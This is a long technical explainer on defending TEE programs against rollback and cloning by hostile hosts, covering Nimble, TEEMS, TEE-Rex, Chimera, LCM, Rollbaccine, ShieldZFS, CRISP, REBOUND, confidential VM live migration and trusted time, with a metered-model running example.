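A hardware counter is slow and ties a program to one machine. A program with a network connection can instead keep its freshness tag in the memory of other TEEs, which the host can't roll back while they keep running. When the program restarts, it requests the current tag from them and compares it with the one in its saved file. Inside a data centre this takes a few milliseconds, less than a TPM write, and working memory doesn't wear out.

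A helper loses the tag when it stops, so designers use a group of helpers and accept an answer only from a *quorum*, the number of members that must agree before an answer counts. The safety of the design then depends on how many members may restart at about the same time, for example in a power cut, and on whether one operator controls them all, since that operator can restart every machine on purpose.

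Suppose the developer of the metered model now allows the customer's server to go online. The developer could keep the count on its own server, but every customer would lose service whenever that server failed. Keeping the count on a group of machines in a cloud avoids this.

### Nimble

Nimble, which Angel and colleagues presented in 2023, is a cloud service that keeps track of the latest state of other TEE programs. It gives each program a *ledger*, a list of blocks that can only grow. A hash links each block to the one before it, so the last block, called the tail, determines the whole history.

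Ordinary cloud storage holds the full ledgers, and processes called coordinators pass messages, but neither has to be trusted. The trusted part is a set of *endorsers*, small programs in TEEs that keep only the tail and length of each ledger in memory. An endorser creates a new signing key every time it starts, and it has no command for returning to an earlier tail.

To save its state, the metered program does the following.

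1. It signs the new state together with the ledger's name and the next position, say 601.
2. It sends this block to a coordinator, which stores it and forwards it to the endorsers.
3. Each endorser checks that 601 is one more than the ledger's current length, moves its tail forward and signs the result.
4. The coordinator collects matching signatures from a majority of the endorsers. Together they form a *receipt*.
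5. The program checks the receipt and only then answers the customer's question.

To read its state after a restart, the program sends a fresh random number, or *nonce*. Each endorser signs its tail, the ledger's length and the nonce. The program accepts the block if a majority signed the same answer with this nonce and the block carries the program's own signature for that position.

The position check also means that if two copies of the program both try to write block 601, the endorsers accept only one. But a receipt for a write contains no nonce, so if the two blocks are identical, the host could show both copies the same receipt. Each copy should therefore include its own random number in every block.

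A program with a lot of data can keep it in ordinary storage and put only a hash in the ledger. It saves the data first, then appends the hash. If it crashes between the two steps, it recovers as ElephantDP does, by registering the newer data. Repeating an append is harmless because only one append can take a given position in the ledger.

### An attempted rollback

Suppose there are three endorsers, A, B and C, so any two are a majority. The customer has used all 1,000 queries. A and B have signed block 1,000, which records an allowance of 0, while C is one block behind because a message arrived late. The customer restarts the program and wants it to accept block 600, with its allowance of 400. Suppose also that the cloud operator is helping the customer. They can try several things:

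- They can replay the old receipt for block 600, but it contains an old nonce.
- They can get A and B to sign the new nonce and then supply block 600. The endorsers' signatures give the position as 1,000, and the program's own signature on the block gives 600, so the program stops.
- They can ask C, which will sign position 999 with its allowance of 1. They need a second matching signature, and neither A nor B will go back.
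- They can restart A, which erases its memory and its key. The new A has a different key that isn't on the list of endorsers, so its signature doesn't count.
- They can restart both A and B. Only C is left, and nobody can obtain a receipt again.

The attackers can't restore an old allowance, because any two majorities of endorsers have at least one member in common. Any majority that answers a read therefore includes an endorser that signed the latest completed write. The attackers can still stop the service.

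### Replacing endorsers

A crashed endorser can't return, so the provider must be able to add new ones. A hostile provider could abuse this by installing endorsers with old tails. Angel and colleagues prevent this with a three-step replacement procedure.

1. A majority of the old endorsers sign their current tails together with the list of new endorsers, then erase their signing keys.
2. The new endorsers load the tails that the coordinator gives them, but don't yet answer requests.
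3. Each new endorser checks the signatures from the old majority. It also checks that a majority of the new endorsers loaded the same tails, and that these tails match or extend every tail the old endorsers signed. The coordinator supplies any blocks that a slow endorser had missed.

Every completed write reached a majority of the old endorsers, so at least one of the signed sets of tails includes it. Nimble stops serving requests during the switch, which took 0.8 seconds with 100,000 ledgers and 7.1 seconds with a million.

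If a majority of endorsers crash before the provider replaces them, Nimble stops permanently. Angel and colleagues suggest that customers keep their own snapshots of the ledger tails and explicitly approve a new instance that starts from one. Starting from an old snapshot would lose recent updates, but the provider can't do this without the customers' approval. For the metered model, the developer must give this approval, since the customer has an incentive to approve a snapshot that restores an old allowance.

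### Nimble's proof and performance

Angel and colleagues proved the safety of Nimble's core protocol in Dafny, a programming language with a proof checker. The proof holds whatever answers the coordinators and the storage give, but it assumes that the TEEs and the cryptography work. It doesn't show that the service keeps running, and it covers the protocol rather than the Rust and C++ code that implements it. The paper gives written proof sketches for the replacement of endorsers. The trusted code is about 2,300 lines long, which is short enough for a customer to audit.

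The performance tests used three endorsers in separate Azure availability zones. With AMD SEV-SNP endorsers and ledgers stored in memory, Nimble handled about 50,000 reads or writes a second, with a median time under 3 ms. This was a best case, because the store kept only one copy of the data. With Azure's replicated table storage, reads were just as fast, but writes dropped to about 3,000 a second, with a median time of 30 to 40 ms, and the slowest sometimes took two seconds. A person waiting for a model's answer would rarely notice the added delay.

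Busy programs can save time by recording their state less often. Angel and colleagues adapted the Hadoop file system, which many companies use for data analysis, to append to Nimble once every 100 operations. Most of the analysis jobs they tested ran no slower. However, a rollback can undo whatever happened since the last append, which at full speed is tens of milliseconds of work. A PIN service couldn't safely record guesses this way, because an attacker could make up to 99 guesses and then erase them.

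### Why ordinary replication fails after a rollback

Many services already keep their data on several machines to survive crashes. The standard protocols work only if a restarted machine still has whatever it last saved. Suppose machines A, B and C store the allowance, and the latest value, 0, has reached A and B. The host restarts B with an old file that contains 400. The next reader contacts B and C. C never received the update, so both return 400. The majority that stored the new value and the majority that the reader contacted overlap only in B, which has lost the update.

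A cautious designer can treat a rolled-back machine as *Byzantine*, meaning that it may behave in any way. Tolerating *f* Byzantine machines normally takes 3*f* + 1 machines, rather than the 2*f* + 1 needed for *f* crashes, and it also takes more messages. This is more protection than the problem needs, because a rolled-back TEE still runs the right code.

Short-lived identities, one of the defences against copies, also stop a restarted machine from returning with old state. Decentralized Thoughts (2023), a blog about distributed computing, explains that 2*f* + 1 machines are then enough if the group agrees on which identities belong to members. Nimble's endorsers work this way. However, a machine must rejoin the group after every restart and copy its state from the others.

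### The restart-rollback model and TEEMS

*RR* (Dinis, Druschel and Rodrigues, 2023) lets machines keep their saved state after a restart. A restarted machine marks its replies as suspicious until it has compared its state with that of other machines. A reader that receives suspicious replies waits for more replies.

The designer sets *M*, the largest number of machines that an attacker could roll back, and *F*, the largest number that may be unreachable at once. If one company runs two data centres with two machines each, a dishonest administrator could roll back all four, so *M* must be at least 4. *F* can be lower, because the two data centres are unlikely to fail together.

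Let *N* be the number of machines, *W* the number that must store a write, *R* the number that must answer a read, and *s* the number of suspicious answers. Three conditions determine the sizes:

- *W* > *M*, so that at least one up-to-date copy survives a rollback.
- *W* ≤ *N* − *F*, so that writes can finish while *F* machines are unreachable.
- *R* > *N* − *W* + min(*s*, *M*), because *N* − *W* machines may have missed the latest write and up to min(*s*, *M*) others may have lost it.

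To keep the group small, Dinis and colleagues choose

*N* = max(*M*, *F*) + *F* + 1, *W* = max(*M*, *F*) + 1, *R* = *F* + min(*s*, *M*) + 1.

With *M* = 4 and *F* = 2, the group has seven machines and each write must reach five of them. A read needs three answers if no machine has restarted recently. If four have restarted, it needs all seven, so one unreachable machine blocks reads until the restarted machines have checked their state.

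The first two conditions together require *M* < *N*, so the model offers no protection if one hostile operator runs every machine. Nimble remains safe in that case.

Dinis and colleagues built the storage service TEEMS on this model. The group stores each file's encryption key, authentication code and location, while the encrypted file is kept in ordinary cloud storage. Reads and writes use a simple protocol called a register, and changes to access rights use a slower one that puts all requests in order. In a test with *M* = *F* = 2, the register handled about 200,000 reads or 110,000 writes a second, as many as a version that tolerates only crashes. A Byzantine version handled about 30,000 reads or 2,000 writes a second.

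### A flaw in the register

Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman (2025) found in *TEE Is Not a Healer* that this register can lose a completed write. The extended version, revised in April 2026, steps through the failure with five machines and *M* = *F* = 2, so a write needs three acknowledgements and a read needs three answers.

1. Machine 1 starts to write a new value. Machine 2 stores it and sends an acknowledgement.
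2. The host restarts machine 2 with its old state.
3. Machine 2 checks its state with machines 3, 4 and 5. None of them has heard of the new value, so machine 2 decides that its old state is current and stops marking its answers as suspicious.
4. Machine 1 stores the value itself and sends it to machine 3. It now has three acknowledgements, including the earlier one from machine 2, and reports that the write succeeded.
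5. A reader asks machines 2, 4 and 5. All three give the old value, and none marks it as suspicious.

The attacker rolled back only one machine, although the design is supposed to tolerate two. The attack worked because machine 1 counted an acknowledgement from before the restart. TEEMS uses this register for its ordinary reads and writes, so it shouldn't be used to enforce a quota until someone repairs the protocol. A repair would add checks that the published speeds don't account for.

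### How many machines are necessary

Keshavarzi and colleagues also proved how many machines a correct register needs. Let *k* be the number of machines that fail, either by rolling back or by crashing without ever staying up again. Let *r* be the number of these that roll back, and *b* the number of other machines that restart harmlessly, with their saved state intact. A register that always works exists if and only if

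*n* ≥ 2*k* + min(*b*, *r*) + 1.

With *k* = *r* = 2, the group needs five machines if there are no harmless restarts, and seven if there are many, as many as for Byzantine failures. More are needed because a restarted machine can't detect whether its saved state is current. The group can leave all restarted machines out of its reads if few restart harmlessly, but if many do, it has to use some of them, and it needs extra machines so that every read includes one that has kept the latest value.

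These limits apply to the group's whole lifetime. Over several years almost every machine restarts, so a practical system needs a way for restarted machines to recover fully.

### Recovery in TEE-Rex

TEE-Rex is an algorithm by Keshavarzi and colleagues that lets any number of machines restart over time, provided the restarts are far enough apart. A restarted machine rebuilds its state from the memory of the others, so the algorithm needs no counter or disk. If one machine may fail permanently, four are enough, because two remain to help when another restarts.

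Each machine has an *incarnation number* that goes up at every restart, and it keeps a list of the highest number it has seen for every other machine. Let *n* be the group size and *d* the number of machines that may fail permanently. A restarted machine recovers as follows.

1. It stops answering ordinary requests, asks *d* + 1 machines for the last incarnation number they recorded for it, and adds one.
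2. It stores the new number on *n* − *d* machines, first provisionally and then as final. The provisional copy prevents it from using the same number twice if it crashes during recovery.
3. It asks *d* + 1 machines for their state and includes the new number in the request. They record the number before they reply.
4. It adopts the newest state it receives and starts answering again.

Every acknowledgement of a write carries the sender's incarnation number and its list. If any list shows a higher number for machine 2 than machine 2's own acknowledgement, the writer discards that acknowledgement and resends the write. This check would have prevented the failure in TEEMS. Machine 3 would have recorded machine 2's restart in step 3, and its later acknowledgement would have carried that record to machine 1.

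Reads and writes each take four message delays when nothing fails, which is the minimum even for a system that tolerates only crashes. The algorithm's safety doesn't depend on how often machines restart, but its progress does. The proof of progress assumes either that restarts are at least 12 maximum message delays apart or that the number of machines that ever crash stays below a limit. If every machine loses power at once, each waits for another's state and the group never resumes. Keshavarzi and colleagues point out that ROTE, a group counter from 2017, writes a value to a quorum and then reads it back from the same machines, so it can get stuck if one of them fails in between.

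*TEE Is Not a Healer* is a theoretical paper and gives no measured speeds. Its failure model leaves out cloning, where a host runs two copies of one machine's program.

### Admitting one copy per machine with Pallas and Aegis

*Pallas and Aegis* (Decouchant, Kozhaya and colleagues, 2026) deals with copies directly. It considers a blockchain whose machines belong to different operators, some of whom are hostile. The machines vote on transactions using the Pallas protocol, and Aegis controls which TEEs may vote.

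When a TEE starts, it generates a nonce and keeps it in memory. Its host sends the group a join request containing the nonce, and the members vote on the request as they would on a transaction. They accept at most one request from each machine per session. A session covers several rounds of voting, and the new TEE can vote from the start of the next one. If the host runs more copies, each has a different nonce, and the group ignores their votes. Members also remember the last session each machine joined, so a host can't use an old request to push out the current TEE.

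A TEE must wait until the next session to be admitted because several leaders may try to start a new round at once. If each leader could admit TEEs immediately, two leaders might admit different copies from the same machine, and the members would disagree about which copy may vote.

The group needs 2(*f* + *u*) + 1 machines to tolerate *f* hostile operators and *u* crashed TEEs at any one time, or five machines when both numbers are 1. If more than *u* TEEs crash together, voting can stall, and the machines switch to a recovery procedure that elects a new set of TEEs. Recovery requires *f* ≤ *u* and the agreement of ⌈3*f*/2⌉ + *u* + 1 machines, or four of the five in the example.

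In tests on Amazon machines in several regions, Pallas processed up to 41% more transactions than existing protocols and had up to 29% lower latency. It also kept working through frequent TEE crashes that stopped competing protocols. The design suits operators who don't trust each other, but it gives no guarantee when a single hostile company runs every machine, because that company controls more than *f* of them.

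### Protecting votes and logs differently in Chimera

Rejoining as a new member is slow when a machine has to copy a lot of data. Updating a counter for every change makes recovery faster but slows normal operation. *Chimera* uses each method for the kind of data that suits it.

Its designers worked with systems such as Raft, in which machines elect a leader for each term and the leader decides the order of updates. A machine may vote only once per term, and it has to store its own vote because the other machines may not have a record of it. Votes change only when the leadership does. The log of updates changes constantly, but the other machines have copies of it.

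Chimera protects the vote with a monotonic counter. Whenever the term advances, the machine increases the counter and then saves the term and its vote to a file. If the power fails between these steps, the counter is ahead of the file, and many programs would be unable to continue. A Chimera machine takes the counter's value as its current term and doesn't vote in that term, so it may miss one vote but can't vote twice in the same term. It then gets any missing part of the log from the other machines.

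The designers tested recovery on 21 Intel TDX machines by restarting ten of them, each with 5 GB of log data.

| Recovery method | Time for one machine to rejoin |
|---|---|
| Chimera | 6.4 seconds |
| A counter update for every change | 6.3 seconds |
| Recovery from other machines' memory | 24.5 seconds, plus a wait of two leadership terms |
| Joining as a new member | 117 seconds |

The counter-only method is just as quick to recover, but it adds two rounds of communication to every update.

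In the smallest group on a local network, Chimera processed 68% more updates than a version with no rollback protection. Most of this gain comes from writing the log to disk in the background, so the comparison is a poor measure of how much rollback protection slows the system. Background writing also means that if a majority of machines lose power together, updates that the group had already confirmed may not be on any disk.

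Chimera's threat model excludes cloning. Its prototype uses a software counter that runs on a group of machines, so the group has to survive as well.

### Letting clients remember

Lightweight Collective Memory (LCM), a 2017 protocol by Brandenburger and colleagues, needs no extra servers because the service's own clients keep a record of its history. Each client stores the sequence number and hash from the last reply it received, and sends both with its next request. The hash covers every operation up to that reply. The enclave compares them with its own record for that client. If they match, it carries out the request, adds it to the hash chain and returns a new number and hash.

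Suppose three employees share a price list. Ann changes a price in operation 10, and the host then restores the state saved after operation 8. Ben, whose last request was operation 7, asks for the price. The operation number and hash he sends match the restored record, so he gets the old price and has no reason to suspect a rollback. Ann's next request exposes it, because she sends the number 10 and a hash that the restored enclave has never produced, but Ben may already have used the wrong price by then.

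A careful host would run one enclave for Ann and another for the other two. LCM guarantees that the host cannot reunite the two groups without being detected, but the host may be able to keep them apart indefinitely. To help clients notice the separation, each reply includes the number of the latest operation that a majority of clients are known to have seen. If the host isolates Ann, this number stops rising for her. It would also stop if her colleagues were on holiday, so she would have to compare hashes with them directly to be sure. She can wait until a majority has seen an important change before relying on it.

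LCM reduced the throughput of an SGX data store by 2% to 28%. The clients store only a small, fixed amount of data, and the service can move to another machine because it isn't tied to a local counter.

The protocol assumes that the clients are honest and trust each other. It therefore can't protect the metered model, where the customer, as both client and host, would throw away the newer hash. A PIN service has the same problem, because someone guessing another person's PIN has no reason to report a rollback.

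### Operators and power cuts

The designs differ most in how they behave when every machine restarts and when one hostile operator runs them all.

| Design | Every machine loses power at once | One hostile operator runs every machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nimble | Stops until customers approve a snapshot | The operator can stop the service but not restore old state |
| Restart-rollback model | Resumes when enough machines are back | The operator can restore old state |
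| TEE-Rex | Stops for good | The operator can stop the service, and the proof doesn't cover copies |
| Pallas and Aegis | The machines elect a new set of TEEs | No guarantee |
| Chimera | May lose confirmed updates that aren't yet on disk | No guarantee |
| LCM | Resumes from the saved file | The operator can mislead clients until they compare histories |

Nimble suits the online version of the metered model best, because it stays safe even if the customer and the cloud provider work together. The developer can reduce the number of writes by reserving queries in blocks, as with a local counter. A customer's server that loses its connection can use up its current block and must then stop.

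### Signal and Microsoft's CCF

At least two production services use groups of this kind. According to *Chimera*, Signal's value recovery service (SVR3) and Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) both run Raft inside TEEs. CCF is a toolkit for building services that several organisations share, and Microsoft's Azure Confidential Ledger runs on it.

Signal needs a group of machines because its servers store the guess counts only in memory. It uses Raft to keep the copies consistent across the servers.

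Angel and colleagues note that CCF treats a restarted machine as a new member. This prevents the machine from returning with old state under its former identity, but the machine has to copy the application's entire state before it can take part again. Copying is quick for a small set of keys but could take hours for a large database. CCF's users must also trust much more code, about 55,500 lines compared with Nimble's 2,300, partly because CCF runs the application's logic as well as protecting its state.

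If all the machines lose their memory, whoever can restart the service may be able to choose which saved state becomes the current one, so buyers of such a service have reason to ask who that is.

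## Protecting the disk of a whole confidential virtual machine

Protecting the whole disk lets the programs on it stay as they are. A company that moves an existing database into a confidential virtual machine can rarely pick out a few values that need a freshness tag, as the designer of a small enclave can, because any of the database's files might matter after a restart. Changing the software also takes a lot of work. The PostgreSQL database has 1.3 million lines of code, and adapting Hadoop's file system to Nimble took three person-months.

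### Why encrypting and authenticating every block is not enough

Linux can encrypt each disk block and store an authentication tag for it. Both the blocks and the tags are stored on the host's disk, so an old copy of the whole disk passes every check, just as an old sealed file does.

*ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that saves its count of password guesses to a file before checking each guess. An attacker who restores an earlier copy of the disk resets this count, as with the PIN service. A program that keeps its data in a database has the same problem, because the database also relies on a disk.

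Files that seldom change can also need protection. *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) notes that rolling back a model's weights can restore a backdoor the developer had removed. The model file in the metered example never changes, but a developer who ships corrected weights should add that file to the list of exposed state.

The host can also choose how much of the disk to restore.

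| What the host restores | A check that misses it | A check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| One block and its tag | A separate tag for each block | Hashes covering the whole file |
| One file and its hashes | Separate hashes for each file | Hashes covering the whole disk |
| The whole disk | Any check stored only on the disk | A value stored somewhere else |

Restoring an old version of a single file can do more harm than restoring an old version of the whole disk. For example, the host could combine this week's customer records with last month's list of who may read them. *Securing Filesystems for Confidential Computing* also describes attacks on the log that a file system replays after a crash. The host can drop or reorder entries in this log while the machine is off, so the file system rebuilds a state that lacks some confirmed changes.

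While the machine is running, it can detect all of these attacks by keeping hashes in its protected memory and checking every read against them. A restart clears that memory, and the host can force one at any time. After a restart, the machine can't distinguish an old disk from one that lost its last few writes in an ordinary crash.

### A hash tree over the disk

A hash tree like the one Intel used for its counters can condense a whole disk into one top hash, the *root*. Each leaf is the hash of one block. A 600 GB disk has about 146 million blocks of 4 KB, so a tree with two branches per node has 28 levels above the leaves. To check a block, the machine hashes it and combines that hash with one neighbouring hash at each level until it reaches the root. Writing a block changes the 28 hashes above it. Keeping the upper levels in memory shortens both checks and writes.

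For data that never changes, the machine can build the hash tree once. Linux's dm-verity does this and suits system images and model weights, but it slows reads. Sommer and colleagues measured read throughput inside a confidential virtual machine at 6.56 GB/s without protection, 4.10 GB/s with ordinary disk encryption and 2.53 GB/s with dm-verity.

For data that changes, the hash tree can detect a rollback after a restart only if the machine gets the latest root from outside the disk, because an old copy of the disk also contains an old tree with a matching root. A hardware counter or a group of other machines can supply the latest root. Updating either one for every block would be too slow, so the designer has to decide which writes require an immediate update.

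### What a database expects from a flush

When a program writes to a file, Linux normally holds the data in memory for a while, and a crash can lose it. A program that must not lose the data calls *fsync*, which returns only once the data is on permanent storage. For example, a database calls fsync before it confirms a payment, so that every confirmed payment is still there after a crash. It can tolerate losing writes made after the last fsync.

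Linux passes these requests to the disk as two flags on a write. FUA requires the disk to make that write permanent before reporting it as finished. PREFLUSH requires the disk to make all writes that finished earlier permanent as well. A crash may lose any write that neither flag covers.

Rollback protection can follow the same rule. It has to secure the new state before fsync returns, but other writes can wait. If fsync returns too early, the database may confirm a payment that the host can still undo.

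Protecting the disk doesn't help a program that doesn't flush its writes. If the password program left out its fsync call, an attacker could crash the machine after each guess, before the new count reached the disk. Chu and colleagues point out that this isn't a rollback attack, since the attacker never changes the disk.

### Copying flushed writes to a second machine

Chu and colleagues built Rollbaccine as a layer between the file system and the disk. It sends every write to at least one backup machine, which also runs in a TEE. It sends ordinary writes in the background, but a write with a flush or force-unit-access (FUA) flag finishes only after the backup confirms that it has received that write and all earlier ones. The main machine handles reads without contacting the backup and checks each block against hashes in its memory.

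After a crash, the restarted machine joins under a new identity, which shuts out any copy still running under the old one. It fetches the hashes from the most up-to-date backup, scans its own disk and replaces every block whose hash doesn't match. The application then resumes from a state that an ordinary crash could have left, with every flushed write intact. Chu and colleagues proved this property for the design, and their prototype passed all 577 crash tests on ext4, a standard Linux file system.

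With the default single backup, Rollbaccine does not resume if both machines restart together, because neither still has trustworthy hashes. A provider that controls both can therefore stop the service but can't restore old data. The customer can make stopping the service harder by renting the backup from another cloud company. In the tests, using another company raised the network round trip from 0.3 to 23 ms.

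The slowdown depends on how often a program flushes. On Azure machines with SEV-SNP, PostgreSQL handled 15% fewer transactions, with 19% higher latency. A web server workload, which never flushes, ran about as fast as before. A mail server workload that flushes every fourth operation lost 71% of its throughput.

Rollbaccine needs 2.4 GB of memory to hold the hashes for a 600 GB disk, or 9.6 MB if it keeps the lower levels of the hash tree on the disk. Recovery is slow because the machine must read the whole disk. In one test this took about six and a half minutes, on top of the time to start the machine. Each 100 GB of damaged data would add about five minutes.

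Chu and colleagues also report that Rollbaccine was 208 times faster than Nimble on Hadoop's write operations when Nimble recorded every operation. The benchmark sends everything through a single thread, and computing Nimble's signatures overloaded that thread. The difference should be much smaller for other programs.

### Registering the root at each flush

*Securing Filesystems for Confidential Computing* presents ShieldZFS, a modified ZFS file system that avoids the second copy of the data. ZFS already stores a checksum of each block in the block that points to it, forming a tree. These checksums only detect accidental corruption, because an attacker can recompute them. ShieldZFS replaces them with cryptographic hashes and links the entries of the recovery log in a hash chain.

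A small registry running on a group of TEEs stores the latest root and the hashes for both ends of the log. This takes 216 bytes per file system. When a program calls fsync, ShieldZFS writes a new log entry to disk, registers the new end of the log, and then returns. If the power fails after the write but before the registration, recovery ignores the extra entry. No program has been told that the entry was safe, because fsync had not returned.

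ShieldZFS updates the root in the opposite order, registering the new root before writing it to disk. The registry keeps the last two roots, so if the machine crashes between the two steps, it can still start from the older one and then restore the later changes from the log. The registry also allows only one active session per file system, so when a second virtual machine mounts the disk, the first loses its session.

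The designers tried 63 attack scenarios, including reordered, missing and rewritten log entries, and the final version detected them all. An early prototype had missed a rewritten first entry in the log. Ordinary ZFS accepted altered logs when the attacker also corrected the checksums.

PostgreSQL ran about 5% slower on ShieldZFS than on ordinary ZFS, and the mail server workload ran 1.7 times slower. The designers report overheads below 10% for everything else, but they also measured a 1.68 times slowdown when overwriting random records in RocksDB, a data store. Switching from ext4 would slow PostgreSQL down more, because it ran 1.2 to 2 times slower on ordinary ZFS than on ext4.

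Certain versions of RocksDB can avoid some of this slowdown because they keep hashes of all their data files in their own log. Storing only that log on ShieldZFS and the data on ext4 made ordinary reads and writes more than four times faster than storing everything on ShieldZFS, with almost no loss of speed for flushed writes.

ShieldZFS detects a rollback but can't repair it. If the host has destroyed the latest data, the owner has to restore a backup and lose recent changes. If the registry is down, flushed writes wait and a crashed machine can't restart.

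### Answering before the counter moves

CRISP, by Hartono and colleagues, protects files for a program in an SGX enclave and needs only a local counter. A runtime layer between the program and the operating system keeps a hash tree over the files and saves the tree's root together with the counter's value. The program needs no changes.

In its simple form, CRISP increments the counter at every flush. If each increment takes 20 ms, the program is limited to 50 flushes a second. The faster form lets fsync return immediately while a background thread combines many flushes into one counter update. Until that update finishes, the host can undo everything in the batch.

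Hartono and colleagues estimate this window at up to 40 ms, twice the counter's write time. It can apparently be longer, since in their tests of a program that only wrote and flushed, the average batch contained 206 flushes and took 63 ms to protect. For MariaDB, another database, they spaced counter updates 100 ms apart to reduce wear, which lengthens the window further. MariaDB reached 83% of its normal speed with these settings. These tests used a counter simulated in software.

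A program can close the window by making CRISP wait until the counter has caught up. A PIN service should do this before every reply. In the write-only program, waiting after just 1% of flushes cut throughput to 31% of its previous level, but a server that signs certificates and uses MariaDB for storage hardly slowed with waits after 20% of flushes, because it writes to the database much less often.

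CRISP also doesn't guarantee the liveness that state continuity requires. If the power fails after the new root reaches the disk but before the counter increments, the program can't restart without a fresh set of files.

CVM-Store, which Sommer and colleagues built for confidential virtual machines, also groups updates. The interval between updates of its external counter can range from 1 to 281 ms, and a crash can return the data to the last completed group. CVM-Store wrote large files at about 99% of the drive's full speed and read them at 81% to 99%, which makes it attractive for loading model weights.

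Rollbaccine, ShieldZFS and CRISP were all tested with TPC-C, a standard benchmark that simulates order processing. Their baselines differ, so the last column can't be used to rank them.

| Design | Flushed data the host can undo | After a rollback | Loss of throughput on TPC-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollbaccine | None | Repairs the disk from the backup | 15%, against an unprotected disk |
| ShieldZFS | None | Stops until the owner restores a backup | About 5%, against ordinary ZFS |
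| CRISP with batching | The current batch, unless the program waits | Stops until the owner restores the right files or starts afresh | 17%, against MariaDB outside SGX |

### Restoring old data on purpose

An administrator who installs a faulty update may need to restore an earlier version. REBOUND, a system by Burke and colleagues, records an authorised restore as a new event. It also addresses a subtler attack on the restore.

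Suppose the administrator wants the most recent version that worked. The list of available versions is on the host's disk, so the host can return last year's list with the seal that was valid then. The newest version on that list has a known security hole, and the administrator chooses it without knowing that the list is old. Burke and colleagues call this a *second-order rollback*, in which the host rolls back the information behind a decision and an authorised person then restores the old version. The host could also use an old list to bring back a version that the administrator had withdrawn.

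REBOUND prevents this by sealing the history along with the current state. It keeps three hash trees, with roots *H*ᵥ for all versions of each file, *H*ₛ for the named snapshots and *H*ₗ for the audit log. It seals a single root

*R* = Hash(*H*ᵥ ‖ *H*ₛ ‖ *H*ₗ)

with the current counter value. A restore then works as follows.

1. A trusted monitor finds the snapshot and checks its entry against the current *R*, which exposes an old list.
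2. It checks that nobody has withdrawn any of the versions in the snapshot. A withdrawn version stays in the tree with a permanent mark, so the host can't hide the withdrawal by leaving something out.
3. It adds the old content as a new version, logs who asked for it and why, and seals the new root under a higher counter value.

If version 5 is faulty and the administrator restores version 3, the result is version 6 with the content of version 3. After a crash, REBOUND increases the counter by two. An attacker may have made the program prepare a file for the next counter value, as in the attack on the digital wallet, and skipping that value makes the file invalid.

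Restoring a software release took about 20 seconds in tests, and REBOUND accounted for less than one second of that. The time per file was about 0.4 seconds at first and rose to between 0.5 and 1 second after 100 releases of 25 files each. This is acceptable for software releases but much too slow for database transactions. Programs also have to be adapted to call REBOUND.

REBOUND can't stop somebody with a stolen administrator account from ordering a harmful restore, although the log will record it. Burke and colleagues suggest requiring several people to approve sensitive commands.

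In the metered model, restoring the whole disk would also restore an old allowance. REBOUND can restore selected files, so the developer could bring back an earlier program without changing the allowance or the list of withdrawn licences. As with Nimble's snapshots, the developer should be the one to approve a restore.

### Moving a running machine

Cloud providers move virtual machines between servers to replace hardware or install updates. In a *live migration*, the machine keeps running except for a short pause. Google Cloud's *Release notes* list live migration as generally available since April 2026 for certain machines with AMD SEV, the predecessor of SEV-SNP.

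Moving a confidential virtual machine safely requires transferring its memory, processor registers, keys and the latest root hash of its disk. Data sealed to the old chip needs a new key, and a counter on the new server must replace the old local one. The source must then be made unable to run again. Stopping it isn't enough if the host can restart it from a sealed file that still matches the old counter.

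Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration*, describe how TDX moves the memory and registers.

1. A small helper TEE on each server checks the other server against a migration policy, and the two exchange encryption keys.
2. The source keeps running while Intel's TDX module encrypts its memory pages and the hosts carry them across.
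3. The module pauses the source and transfers the processor state and any pages that have changed since.
4. The source sends a start token and can no longer run. Only then may the destination start, fetching any remaining pages as it needs them.

The rule that only one instance may run depends on complicated code. Swidowski and colleagues found a flaw that let a host switch a machine into debug mode while the destination was importing it. The host could then read the machine's entire memory and, as SecurityWeek reported, build a second machine from it. Intel (2026) rated the advisory high severity and released a fix. Google found no sign that anyone had used the flaw against its customers. A customer who allows migration should check that the attestation shows a patched version of the module.

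*Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (Vasileaidis, Schunter and colleagues, 2025) describes TALOS, a system for moving single enclaves, built for SGX and for Keystone, a TEE for RISC-V processors. A trusted organiser certifies each server once and is not involved in later moves. The source server suspends the program, encrypts its state and sends it to the target with a random number. The target loads the state, starts the program and records its memory layout and its first calls to the operating system. It then sends back a code computed from these records and the random number. If the code matches the expected value, the source ends the original program and marks it as moved. Otherwise, it cancels the migration.

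Vasileaidis and colleagues report that the whole process takes about 550 ms, but their timings for the separate phases add up to about 807 ms. Either delay would be acceptable for an occasional move.

The protocol is weakest at the target's reply, because the host can block it. The source must then either resume, which leaves two copies running, or stay suspended, which means a lost message has stopped the program. If each server's list of running programs has to survive a restart, it also needs rollback protection, because the host could otherwise restore an entry from before the move.

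For the metered model, a counter on each server allows a safer order of steps. The target first stores the encrypted state without starting the program. The source then increases its counter without saving a matching file, which makes all its old files useless. It also signs a release for that target, which starts the program only when it has the release. If the release is lost in transit, the host can deliver it again without creating a second copy at the source. The target must record in its counter that it has used the release, because otherwise the customer could start the program from the same package twice and get the remaining allowance both times.

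## Telling the time when the host controls the clock

A counter can enforce a total limit of 1,000 queries, but not a limit of 100 queries a day. To enforce a daily limit, the program has to know how much time has passed, and the host controls most of the clocks. Leases, such as those Fernandez and colleagues use to limit copies, also need a trustworthy clock.

### Order, elapsed time and calendar time

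A program may need to know the order of two events, the time that passed between them, or the date. A monotonic counter gives only the order. If one record is numbered 7 and another 8, record 8 came later, but the gap could be a second or a month, because the counter changes only when it is incremented.

A program needs to measure elapsed time to enforce a lease or a one-hour lockout after wrong PINs. This requires something that ticks at a known speed. The program needs the calendar date to reject an expired certificate or end a chip licence on a fixed date. This also requires a trusted starting point from outside the machine. One trusted reading of the date is enough if the program can reliably measure the time elapsed since then.

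An inexact clock is often good enough if the designer knows which way it can be wrong. A program that enforces a daily limit needs a clock that never runs fast, because it must not refill the allowance early. A lease holder must stop relying on the lease before it ends, so its clock must never run slow.

### How the host distorts time

The simplest attack is to set the system clock. A program that reads the time from the operating system gets whatever value the host chooses.

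The host can also pause the program. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, lists pausing and resuming a guest at will among a hostile hypervisor's powers. A program that reads the time as 11:59 and is then paused for a week still has 11:59 in memory when it resumes.

Anwar and Srivastava point out in *Applications and Challenges in Securing Time* that the host can't change a clock's encrypted reply but can delay it, so that the time is wrong when it arrives.

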